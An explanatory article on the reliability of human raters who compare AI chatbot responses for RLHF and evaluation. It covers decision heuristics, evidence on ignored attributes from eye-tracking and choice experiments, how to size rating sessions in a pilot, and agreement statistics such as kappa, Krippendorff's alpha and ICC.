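# How reliably people compare AI responses that differ in many ways, and how to tell which differences they ignore

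## What a rater has to do when comparing two AI responses

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to compare the models' responses. A rater reads a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and two or more responses to it, then chooses one or scores each. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) writes the two-response version as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns 1 if the rater prefers one response, −1 if they prefer the other, and 0 if they are indifferent. The rater gives only this overall rating, however long the responses are and however many ways they differ.

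Developers use these judgements to evaluate models, by counting how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's. They also use them in training, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developers then use the results to build a reward model, which can score any possible output, and adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In either case, if raters reward something by accident, training pushes the model towards more of it.

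Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure medicine, and a rater has to compare two answers of about 600 words each. Near the end, answer A correctly warns that regular use of ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the medicine, while answer B says that regular use makes no difference. The answers are otherwise equally accurate. A covers slightly more ground. B is better formatted, with headings and a short summary at the top, and it is a little shorter and friendlier. The answers differ in five attributes, meaning respects in which one response can be better than another: accuracy, completeness, clarity, brevity and tone.

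### The standard model of the choice

The usual way to describe such a choice gives each response a value, the weighted sum of its attributes:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x is how well the response does on an attribute, and w is the weight, how much a difference in that attribute moves the rater's choice. The chance of choosing A is then a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

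With scores out of ten and weights invented for the purpose, the ibuprofen case looks like this:

| Attribute | Weight | A | B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 7 | 6 | +0.2 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 5 | 8 | −0.9 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | −0.1 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 6 | 7 | −0.1 |
| Value | | 8.5 | 7.4 | +1.1 |

A difference of 1.1 gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. Without accuracy in the sum, the difference is −0.9 and A's chance falls to 29%. The accuracy difference comes from one statement near the end of a 600-word answer, so that statement determines which response most raters prefer.

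The choice is partly random because the model adds a random component to each response's value to represent everything the attributes leave out. Larger weights can therefore mean either that raters have stronger preferences or that they choose more consistently. Doubling every weight in the table, for example, raises the chance of choosing A from 75% to 90% without changing how much accuracy matters relative to clarity.

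In AI training, this logistic model is called Bradley–Terry, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the common way to turn preference feedback into rewards. Developers normally fit one value per response and never see the attributes behind it. The paper also disputes the model on psychological grounds, arguing that people judge a decision partly by what else could have happened, so they can prefer a decision whose actual outcome was worse.

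A more important assumption for rating studies is that people make trade-offs between all the attributes on offer. Hensher (2012), in *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making*, points out that this assumption is standard practice. With the weights above, five extra points of clarity make up for three lost points of accuracy. Many people would refuse that trade in medical advice. Others would never consider it, because they don't add up weighted scores.

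### Shortcuts that people use instead

Researchers have long doubted that people compute this sum. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the computations that economic theory ascribed to them. He proposed that they instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look only for a satisfactory one. For example, a house seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and decides on each offer as it arrives. This is now called satisficing. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, define it more precisely as considering the options one at a time and choosing the first that reaches a cutoff on every attribute. If a rater's cutoff is five out of ten, both ibuprofen answers pass, and the rater picks whichever came first.

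Another shortcut, which Payne and colleagues call the lexicographic rule, is to decide on the most important attribute alone and go to the next only to break a tie. A rater who puts accuracy first will choose A if they notice the warning. If they miss it, they will see a tie on accuracy, move on to clarity and choose B, still believing that they put accuracy first.

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) introduced the rule of that name. The chooser selects one aspect, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. The order is partly random because an aspect's chance of being selected is proportional to its importance, as Monash University's *Elimination-By-Aspects Model* explains. If the pass mark for the ibuprofen answers is six, accuracy removes B, clarity or brevity removes A, and completeness and tone remove neither. If importance follows the weights in the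 table, accuracy is selected before clarity and brevity 56% of the time (0.5 out of 0.9), so A has a 56% chance of winning, compared with 75% under the weighted sum.

Each of these rules can be a sensible choice. Payne and colleagues ran ten decision rules through computer-generated problems and scored them on a scale from 0, for picking at random, to 1, for the full weighted sum. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. Where the weights differed widely, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.9 with roughly 40% of the weighted sum's effort. Under the tightest limit on steps, the weighted sum fell to about 0.2 in one condition because it ran out of steps before it had covered all the options. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. But the simulated choosers never misread a value, and reading values correctly is a large part of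 the difficulty for a rater of AI responses.

Which rule people use depends on the task. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982), a review that covers Payne's own 1976 experiment, reports that people choosing between two options tended to weigh good points against bad. With more options, they turned to elimination. The pattern held for 17 of 18 subjects in 1976, but for only 14 of 25 in a follow-up two years later. This is mildly encouraging for AI rating, where people usually compare two responses, though none of those subjects had to find the attributes in 1,200 words of prose.

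Payne, Bettman and Johnson built a general theory on such results in a 1993 book. *The Effects of Task Demands and Cognitive Resources on Information Acquisition* (Peron, 2007) summarizes the theory as predicting that people adopt strategies that take less effort once a decision demands more than their cognitive resources allow. Peron objects that nobody had tested the predictions systematically, and that the theory does not sufficiently separate complex decisions from difficult ones. The second objection seems apt here, because comparing the ibuprofen answers is not very complex, with two options and five attributes, but is difficult for anyone who does not know the pharmacology.

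A rater's choices often don't reveal which rule the rater used. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, proved that the multinomial logit model, which extends the logistic formula to any number of options, is a special case of elimination by aspects. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't prove that raters added up the differences between the responses.

### Attributes in a table and attributes in a text

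Most research on ignored attributes comes from choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options described by attributes that the researcher varies. *Decision heuristic or preference?* analyses a typical one from British health care. Managers responsible for clinicians whose performance had raised concerns chose eleven times between two packages of outside support, or neither. The packages varied in five attributes: advice, facilitation, clinical assessment, behavioural assessment and cost. A manager could attend to or ignore each of the five, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. Researchers call it non-attendance when a person chooses without taking an attribute into account at all, which makes that attribute's weight in the formula zero.

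In an experiment like this, a table lists each attribute and its level. The manager may skip the row for cost but does not have to work out what the cost is. The researcher also varies the attributes separately, so an expensive package is sometimes the better one and sometimes not. A rater comparing AI responses has no such table. To judge the accuracy of answer B, the rater has to read to the end, notice the statement about regular use, see that it contradicts answer A, and know or look up which of the two is right. The attributes are also not varied separately, since B's reassurance and its good formatting come in the same text.

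Older work on decisions suggests which attributes raters neglect. Payne's review describes the psychologist Paul Slovic's principle that people tend to use information that is explicitly displayed, in the form in which it appears, and to discount or ignore whatever they must infer, transform or hold in memory. Raters can see headings directly, but they have to infer accuracy, and when the answers are long they must also remember a statement from one while looking for its counterpart in the other. Slovic's argument concerned simpler displays such as gambles, so applying it to AI responses is an inference, though a natural one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly suggests, but does not test, that chatbot users comparing two responses may read less carefully when the responses are long and detailed.

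### Four different reasons for the same choice

A rater who prefers answer B may have got there in any of these ways:

- **Not seeing the attribute.** The rater stopped at B's summary, or skimmed, and never reached the statements about regular use.
- **Seeing it and disregarding it.** The rater noticed that the answers conflict and left the conflict out of the decision, perhaps to save the trouble of checking.
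- **Giving it a small weight.** The conflict counted, but formatting counted for more.
- **Misjudging it.** The rater read both statements, cared which was right, and believed the wrong one.

Using the table's numbers, A has a 29% chance of being chosen if the rater doesn't notice accuracy, disregards it, or wrongly judges the two answers to be equally accurate. If the rater gives accuracy a small weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the chance is 33%. Distinguishing 33% from 29% with conventional statistical confidence would take about 1,800 independent ratings of each kind, for this one pair of answers. Hensher makes the same point about choice experiments, where a weight of zero is hard to distinguish from a very low one. Statistical models can better distinguish these cases by using many different choices from each person, but the outcome of a single comparison doesn't show which one occurred.

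The remedies differ. Better layout might help a rater who did not see the statement, but it won't help one who saw it and trusted the wrong answer. That rater needs a reference source or more expertise. If a rater gave the difference little weight, there may be nothing to fix, provided the study is meant to learn what people care about.

Disregard is the hardest to interpret, because people may skip an attribute either to save effort or because they do not value it. *Decision heuristic or preference?* tried to separate the two reasons. If managers skipped attributes mainly to save effort, those who already knew the support service should have skipped fewer, because the choice was easier for them. But by the paper's estimates, about 5% of the familiar managers considered all five attributes, compared with 17% of the unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this difference to what the groups valued.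 That conclusion assumes that familiarity makes the choice easier, and the unfamiliar group had only 113 people. Still, the result suggests that ignoring an attribute is not always laziness, and a rater who disregards the tone of an answer about drug interactions may be doing the job well.

There is direct evidence of misjudgement in how people rate AI responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites work by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. B's flat assurance that regular use makes no difference could seem more accurate than it is for the same reason. A rater misled in this way would truthfully say that they chose on accuracy.

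### Why agreement is not enough

Rating studies often report how much their raters agree. Agreement between raters is a form of reliability, as is one rater's consistency when shown the same pair again. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a hundred raters all miss the statement near the end and choose B for its formatting, they agree perfectly, but their verdict is no evidence that B is more accurate.

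In a less extreme case, any two raters who weigh all five attributes as in the table will make the same choice about 63% of the time, and most raters will choose the right answer. If all the raters overlook accuracy, most will choose the wrong answer, but agreement will only fall to 59%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers must ask whether ratings are valid before asking how to combine them. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped, and reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

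Validity also depends on the raters' role, and Coyne's analysis distinguishes three. Raters may stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standards to new cases. They may supply evidence, about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the population, to decide how a system should behave. Agreement is a sensible check when raters apply the designers' standards or supply evidence about a fact, but not when they represent a public that may well be divided. The ibuprofen comparison mixes these roles in a single overall rating. Whether regular use matters is a question of fact, on which a pharmacist can overrule any number of raters, but which tone is better is a matter of preference that a pharmacist can't settle for them.

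## Deciding how many attributes, responses and comparisons to give a rater

The designer of a rating study controls how much each rater has to take in by choosing how many attributes the rater must weigh, how many responses are on screen at once, how many comparisons make up a session, and how long the texts are. If any of these is too high, raters may start to skip things. Setting them too low means the study yields fewer judgements for the money, or covers only answers much shorter than the ones people get from chatbots.

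Researchers have tested the first three in choice experiments, which present the attributes in tables. Some results look alarming and others reassuring, and the reasons they differ matter more for AI rating than any single number.

### More attributes

Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked people's eyes while they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither, for joint pain or insomnia. The 32 participants, mostly staff at an Australian university, each made eight choices, with three to eight attributes per medicine. Half of them started with the smallest choices and half with the largest, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers counted an attribute as missed if a participant's gaze never rested on it for either medicine. The share of participants who looked at every attribute fell steeply:

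| Attributes | Joint pain | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | – |
| 6 | – | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

Even this count is generous, because it includes attributes that participants glanced at for only one of the two medicines. In the last eight-attribute choice, only 41% of participants looked at every attribute of the complementary medicine.

Spinks and Mortimer also estimated how the number of missed attributes depends on the number shown, n, allowing for differences such as age and education:

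missed attributes = 0.578n − 0.036n² + other factors

Going from three attributes to eight therefore adds 0.578 × 5 − 0.036 × (64 − 9) ≈ 0.9 missed attributes. This is less alarming than the table, because although half the participants missed something in the last choice, they missed only about one of the eight attributes on average. The formula is unreliable beyond eight attributes, where the data stop. Its curve peaks there, so it would predict fewer misses with twelve attributes than with eight.

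The sharpest drop came between four and five attributes, but the researchers also introduced realistic product labels at that point, which gave participants much more to read. The labels may have caused more of the drop than the fifth attribute did, and they are arguably the closer parallel to rating AI responses.

Only 10 of the 32 people looked at the same share of the attributes in all eight choices, and Spinks and Mortimer conclude that most people don't follow one consistent strategy. This measure is rough, because it counts people as inconsistent if they read everything in a small table but skip attributes in a large one, and it can miss changes in which attributes a person skips. Still, the result is a reason not to sort raters into careful and careless, since a rater who reads everything in an easy comparison may skip attributes in a hard one.

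The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because the study had only 32 participants, most of them with university degrees. Much larger choice experiments found that people cope better. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) had thousands of Americans on two online survey platforms choose between candidates for the US Senate. Every candidate had four core attributes, such as party and position on health care. The number of filler attributes, such as the name of a famous relative, varied by group from 0 to 35. If the fillers made people careless, the core attributes should have influenced their choices less.

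Adding fillers weakened the effects of the other attributes, but only slightly. On the first platform, with no fillers, sharing the respondent's party made a candidate about 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen. With fillers, this effect never fell below about 15 points. The declines were somewhat larger on the second platform, where respondents took fewer surveys. For example, the effect of sharing the respondent's position on same-sex marriage fell from 19 points to 12 with 35 fillers.

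Trivia about relatives is easy to skip. In a second experiment, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the fillers were things a guest might care about, such as the material of the pillows. The effect of an ocean view fell from 17.5 points with no fillers to 14 with six and 8 with eighteen. The effect of free internet fell from 30 points to 13. The core attributes lost influence in roughly equal proportion, so their order of importance stayed the same.

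Bansak and colleagues attribute these declines to satisficing, but some decline would occur even if everyone paid full attention. Suppose an ocean view is worth one point to someone. By the logistic formula, they choose the room with the view 73% of the time when the rooms are otherwise equal. Now add a second attribute, worth two points, that is equally likely to favour either room. They choose the room with the view 95% of the time when the second attribute also favours it and 27% when it favours the other room, which averages 61%. The view's effect, measured as the distance from 50%, has roughly halved even though the person considered both attributes. The hotel results may therefore overstate how much people skipped.

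Adding an attribute can even make people look longer at the others. Genie and Ryan (2023), in *Keeping an eye on cost*, tracked the eyes of 104 people choosing between appointments with a British family doctor. About half saw four attributes, and the rest saw the same four plus a cost. People who saw the cost spent 5.3 seconds per choice looking at the attributes, compared with 3.7 seconds for those who didn't. About half of the extra time went to the cost, and the rest went to the other four attributes, which people looked at for 22% longer. Pupil size, which increases with mental effort, did not differ significantly between the groups. Seeing a cost may have made people take the whole choice more seriously, though, so a fifth attribute that nobody cares about might not have the same effect.

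The designer of an AI rating study has less control than these experimenters had. The two ibuprofen answers differ in five attributes no matter how many the instructions mention, but the designer can choose how many attributes to ask about and which pairs of answers to show.

Asking about fewer attributes also has a drawback, which Bansak and colleagues call masking. If a table gives a candidate's party but not their position on health care, people guess the position from the party, and the measured effect of party then includes some of the effect of that position. Similarly, if a study of AI responses asks only about clarity and tone, raters who think answer A is more accurate may give it a higher score for clarity because they have nowhere else to record the difference. It is therefore better to ask about every attribute the study needs and no others. Five or fewer seems reasonable for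 a first pilot, though the evidence for this comes from studies that used tables.

### More responses at once

The case against showing many options together is stronger. Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, ran two eye-tracking choice experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants. They varied the number of product attributes and the number of options. With more options, people skipped significantly more attributes and sometimes ignored entire options. Grebitus and Roosen conclude that two options are better than four.

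An eye-tracking experiment at Duke University in 2019 had a similar result. Each of 122 people made 120 choices between candidates for US president, using tables with two or three candidates and five, eight or eleven attributes. Adding a third candidate reduced the share of table cells that people looked at by about ten percentage points. It also made people more likely to go through one candidate at a time and form an overall impression, whereas they compared candidates attribute by attribute more often when there were two.

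Each statement about regular ibuprofen use looks plausible alone, so a rater would need to compare across rows to catch the contradiction between the answers. Comparing answers is already difficult in prose, and with four on screen the rater would have to check each statement against three others.

Ranking several responses at once takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. Ranking four 600-word answers to a 50-word question gives six pairwise results for about 2,450 words of reading, whereas six separate comparisons would take 7,500. But a rater who overlooks a false statement in one answer may get all three pairs that include it wrong. The six results therefore provide less information than six separate judgements, and treating them as independent will understate the uncertainty. For long answers that differ in accuracy, showing two at a time is safer.

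### Why average results can hold up when people skip more

In the Duke experiment, people looked at 71% of the cells in the smallest table and 45% in the largest, but the estimated effects of the attributes changed little. Candidates who strongly supported gun control were more likely to be chosen than those who strongly opposed it, by 52 percentage points in the smallest table and 46 in the largest. The effect of party fell from 16 points to 10.

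Part of the explanation is that people looked at more cells in larger tables, even though they looked at a smaller share of them. They looked at about 7 of the 10 cells in the smallest table and about 15 of the 33 in the largest. They also looked most often at the three policy positions, which had the largest effects on their choices. If people skip mainly what they would have given little weight, their choices hardly change. For individuals, however, the link between looking and choosing was loose. When attributes were ranked by how much a person looked at them and by how much they affected that person's choices, the typical correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

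The other reason is that researchers vary the attributes separately over many choices, so if some people overlook an important attribute, its estimated effect shrinks but usually keeps its direction. A developer comparing two particular responses doesn't have this protection.

We can illustrate the difference with the weights invented for the ibuprofen answers. Suppose half the raters overlook accuracy. In a choice experiment with many pairs that differ only in accuracy, people would pick the more accurate answer 69% of the time instead of 88%, and the researcher would still correctly conclude that accuracy matters. But in the ibuprofen pair, A is more accurate while B is better formatted, shorter and friendlier, and the share choosing A falls from 75% to 52%. If more than about 54% of raters overlook accuracy, most raters will choose B. Stable averages in choice experiments are therefore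 weak evidence that a rating study will get individual pairs right, especially if the less accurate response tends to be more polished.

### Overloaded or uninterested

Researchers disagree about why people skip attributes (Hess, 2014, *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*). Some think people skip them because the survey overburdens them, so surveys should be simple. Others think people can work out which attributes matter to them, so surveys should include everything that might be relevant. On this second view, leaving out an attribute that matters to some people is worse than including one that others will ignore.

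Hess tested whether ignored attributes do harm. In an online choice experiment, 916 rail travellers made eight choices between three journeys, described by fare, travel time, seat reservation, wifi and ticket flexibility. They then said which of the last three attributes they had ignored, and only 24% said they had considered all three. Everyone then made six more choices, without the attributes they said they had ignored. If those attributes had been a burden, removing them should have changed how people valued the others, or made their choices less random.

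Hess found no systematic difference. One group, the 16% who had said they ignored all three attributes, chose more randomly after the cut, when they had only fare and travel time left to compare. Hess suggests the shorter version may have been so simple that they lost interest, though they may also have been less attentive to begin with. Everyone saw the full version first, so they could have carried habits from it into the second part. Hess also warns that the result may not hold with more than five attributes, or with unfamiliar ones.

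The medicine experiment fits the overload view better. Most participants told Spinks and Mortimer that every attribute was potentially relevant to their decision, though perhaps partly out of politeness, yet on average about 16% of them never looked at the price. The two views are compatible, because the amount of information seems to affect how much people skip, and their interests affect which parts they skip.

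Raters' interests are a poor guide to which parts of a prose answer they can safely skip. In a table, a rail traveller who doesn't care about wifi can skip the row labelled wifi, and Spinks and Mortimer suggest that some people decide from an attribute's label whether to read the rest. The false statement in answer B has no label, so even a rater who cares most about accuracy can't know before reading it that this sentence near the end is the one that matters. Even if Hess is right about tables, raters of AI responses may still skip things that are important to them.

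### More comparisons, and longer ones

People in choice experiments can make many choices before the quality drops. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) asked people on the same two online platforms to make up to 30 choices. Satisficing increased detectably but only slightly, and they conclude that similar studies can assign dozens of choices. In the Duke experiment, choices remained about equally informative across all 120.

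There are still signs that people put in less effort as they go on. Genie and Ryan's participants spent less time looking at the attributes in choices nine to twelve than in choices five to eight, and their pupils were slightly smaller. At Duke, the share of cells that people looked at in the smallest table fell from about 75% to 70% over a block of 20 choices. Practice may explain this as much as fatigue does, since people learn where to find the attributes they care about. Raters comparing chatbot answers can't learn this in the same way, because the important sentence can be anywhere in the next pair.

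People also choose from a table very quickly. The typical participant at Duke made all 120 choices in under 35 minutes, or at most about 17 seconds each. At that pace, 30 choices take less than nine minutes, which is less time than it takes to read two pairs of 600-word answers.

In the ibuprofen comparison, the question is about 50 words long and the two answers are 600 words each, so the rater has about 1,250 words to read. That takes 5.2 minutes at an assumed 240 words a minute. Twenty such comparisons take 104 minutes, not counting time for rereading, looking up a fact or deciding. If the rater also spends two minutes on each comparison checking whether ibuprofen interferes with the medicine, the total is 144 minutes.

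The budget changes quickly with the length of the answers:

| Words per answer | Minutes to read one comparison | Comparisons read in 45 minutes | Time to read 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 30 | 29 minutes |
| 600 | 5.2 | 8 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 2,000 | 16.9 | 2 | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 1 | 14 hours |

These are minimum times for someone who reads every word once. Reading speeds differ between people and texts, so a pilot should measure them. At 300 words a minute, the twenty ibuprofen comparisons still take 83 minutes, and at 200 they take just over two hours. Technical material, code and step-by-step records of an AI agent's actions could easily take longer to read than ordinary prose.

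The budget also shows when a study has made careful reading impossible. Raters who are expected to finish 20 of these comparisons an hour have three minutes for each, enough to read 720 words. A rater who starts at the top will finish the question and answer A, including its warning, but read only the first 70 words of answer B, which contain its summary but not its false statement. They could skim both answers, but then they might miss the warning as well. Paying a fixed amount per comparison creates the same pressure without a time limit, because raters can earn more per hour by reading less.

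Long answers therefore mean either fewer comparisons or less reading per comparison. A study of 1,000 pairs as long as the ibuprofen example, with three raters each, needs 260 hours for reading alone. If the budget covers only half of that, rating 500 pairs properly is usually better than rating 1,000 at twice the speed. More pairs reduce random error, but they don't help raters catch a false statement that most of them don't have time to reach. Some layout changes can also reduce the load without removing any text.

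Results from tables apply to prose mainly in their direction. People look at a smaller share of the information when there is more of it, and adding options reduces that share further. The specific limits, such as 35 attributes or 30 choices, do not carry over because they come from tasks that take seconds, with labelled attributes and often familiar subjects.

### Choosing the size in a pilot

There is no general limit on how much to give a rater, so each study has to find its own. Spinks and Mortimer, who ran their experiment alongside the pilot of a larger one, argue that eye tracking during a pilot can show when people skip so much of the extra information that adding it is self-defeating. A rating study can do something similar without eye tracking by including planted differences in some pairs. These are differences put into a response on purpose, so the researcher knows what an attentive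 rater should notice.

1. Work out the reading time first. Time a few people reading typical pairs with care, and use the slower ones to set the session length. If the plan allows less time than they need, change it before testing anything else.

2. Start with two responses at a time and a short list of attributes. For 600-word answers and a 45-minute session, that means about six comparisons with two minutes of checking each, or eight with none.

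3. Prepare pairs with planted differences that matter for the study. For the ibuprofen question, one version of an answer could include the correct warning and the other the false reassurance. Put some of these differences near the beginning of the text, some in the middle and some near the end.

4. Assign raters at random to two or three sizes, for example six or twelve comparisons per session. Change one thing at a time. If the longer sessions also have longer texts, the pilot can't show which of the two caused the problem.

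5. Shuffle the order of the pairs for each rater. Otherwise a hard pair that always comes last will look like fatigue.

6. Compare how often raters choose the correct response at each size, early and late in the session, and for differences near the start and the end of the text. Record the time taken as well, but don't use it as the main test. In Genie and Ryan's experiment people spent longer on the larger task, and this was a sign of more attention.

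7. Choose the largest size at which raters still find the planted differences often enough. Decide what counts as often enough before looking at the results. A study of medical answers should accept far fewer misses than a study of tone.

The pilot needs enough ratings to detect a drop in accuracy that matters. If raters choose the correct response 80% of the time in short sessions and 60% in long ones, about 80 independent ratings of planted pairs at each session length give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% requires about 200 ratings at each length. Ratings from the same person are not independent, so a pilot that collects several from each rater should have more than these totals, and recruiting more raters is better than giving each one more planted pairs.

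If raters miss too much even at the smallest size, shortening the sessions further probably won't help, because they may be noticing the false statement but misjudging it.

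## Measuring how far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Planted differences show how often raters are right, but only for the few pairs where the researcher knows the answer. For all the other pairs, the researcher can check whether another rater makes the same choice (agreement) or whether the same rater makes it again later (self-consistency). The measure to use depends on what the raters recorded:

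| What the raters recorded | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A choice between two responses, from two raters | Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| A choice with degrees, such as "slightly better", from two raters | Weighted kappa |
| Choices or ratings from several raters who did not all judge every pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Scores on a numerical scale | Intraclass correlation |
| A second judgement of the same pair by the same rater | Percentage of repeats that favour the same response |

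*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), a review of 132 publications on the quality of human labelling, cites a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent. The review adds that it is usually unclear which one to rely on or what value counts as good.

### Two raters choosing between two responses

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how the study treats ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and contradicted each other in only 10%. In the other 46%, one person called a tie and the other had a preference. Agreement is 44% if those cases count as disagreements and 90% if they don't, so a study that allows ties should report both figures.

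Two raters will also agree on some pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each verdict. Suppose two raters agree on 72% of pairs and each chooses response A half the time. By chance, both would choose A in 25% of pairs and both would choose B in another 25%, so p_e = 0.5 and κ = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. A κ of 0 means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

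Kappa depends on what the labels A and B stand for. If the researcher decides at random which response to call A, both raters will choose A about half the time and κ will be 0.44, as above. Now suppose the researcher relabels the same judgements by model, and both raters preferred the newer model's response in 80% of pairs. Chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and κ falls to (0.72 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.13, although the judgements are the same. The baseline is no longer two people tossing coins but two people who know only that the newer model usually wins, which is the better comparison if the study is meant to find the cases where it loses.

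Raters tend to agree more when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters decided whether an AI response broke one specified rule, and they agreed in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. Agreement on overall preferences varies much more. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people agreed 94.4% of the time about responses to ordinary prompts but 40.0% (± 43.1) of the time when the prompts were personalized for a particular user. The sample was small, so only the direction of the difference is informative. The paper suggests that the personalized comparisons required more reading, involved more constraints, and asked raters to judge for someone whose tastes they might not share.

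### Scales and larger groups of raters

In many studies, raters judge how much better one response is. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, even one between "A much better" and "A slightly better", so these studies use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance between the two ratings. On a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, the penalty is 1 when two raters favour the same response to different degrees, 4 when they slightly favour opposite responses, and 16 when they strongly favour opposite responses.

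Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, report this measure for two large sets of human preferences. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs. The HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out the preferences from the differences between the scores.

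When more than two raters take part, and each sees only some of the pairs, Krippendorff's alpha is usually the better choice. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the kappa example, D_o is 0.28 and D_e is 0.50, so alpha is also 0.44, apart from a small correction for sample size. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. The software package *krippendorffsalpha* has built-in distances for categories, ranks and two kinds of numerical scale.

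*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used alpha because its ratings were on a ranked scale and no rater saw every pair. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity. A day later, they separately rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form, such as layout and style. In each round, each person also rated three of the pairs twice, with the two responses in the opposite order the second time.

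| Similarity of | Alpha | Two raters within one point | Same rater, exactly the same rating | Same rater, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.606 | 84.1% | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall | 0.373 | 78.1% | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Meaning | 0.329 | 81.5% | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Raters seem to agree much better about form than about meaning, which fits the idea that people can see headings directly but have to infer content. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. They edited some responses to make the form vary more, and they left out the pairs with the highest and lowest scores on an automated measure of similarity in meaning. Alpha is lower when the items are hard to tell apart, because the ratings bunch together and chance disagreement shrinks. For example, if raters' typical disagreement is 0.6, alpha is 0.60 when chance disagreement is 1.5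 but 0.33 when it is 0.9. This may also be why raters were within one point of each other more often for meaning than for overall similarity, even though alpha was lower for meaning.

### One rater or the average of several

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

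ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters is the variation from some raters scoring everything higher than others, and V_error is everything left over. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version, called consistency, leaves out V_raters and suits studies that only need to know which response scored higher. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically stricter than others.

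Averaging the scores of k raters divides V_raters and V_error by k, so the average is more reliable than one rater. If a single rater's reliability is R, the reliability of the average is:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a small, old language model, GPT-2, from 0 to 100. The ICC was 0.996, but this describes the average of all nine. Working backwards through the formula gives 0.965 for one rater, close to the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. These people really did agree closely, perhaps because the answers of such a weak model are easy to tell apart. Other groups of nine can have a respectable average while agreeing poorly as individuals:

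| One rater | Average of three | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

With enough raters, the average rating from almost any group looks reliable. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, a study outside AI, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265.

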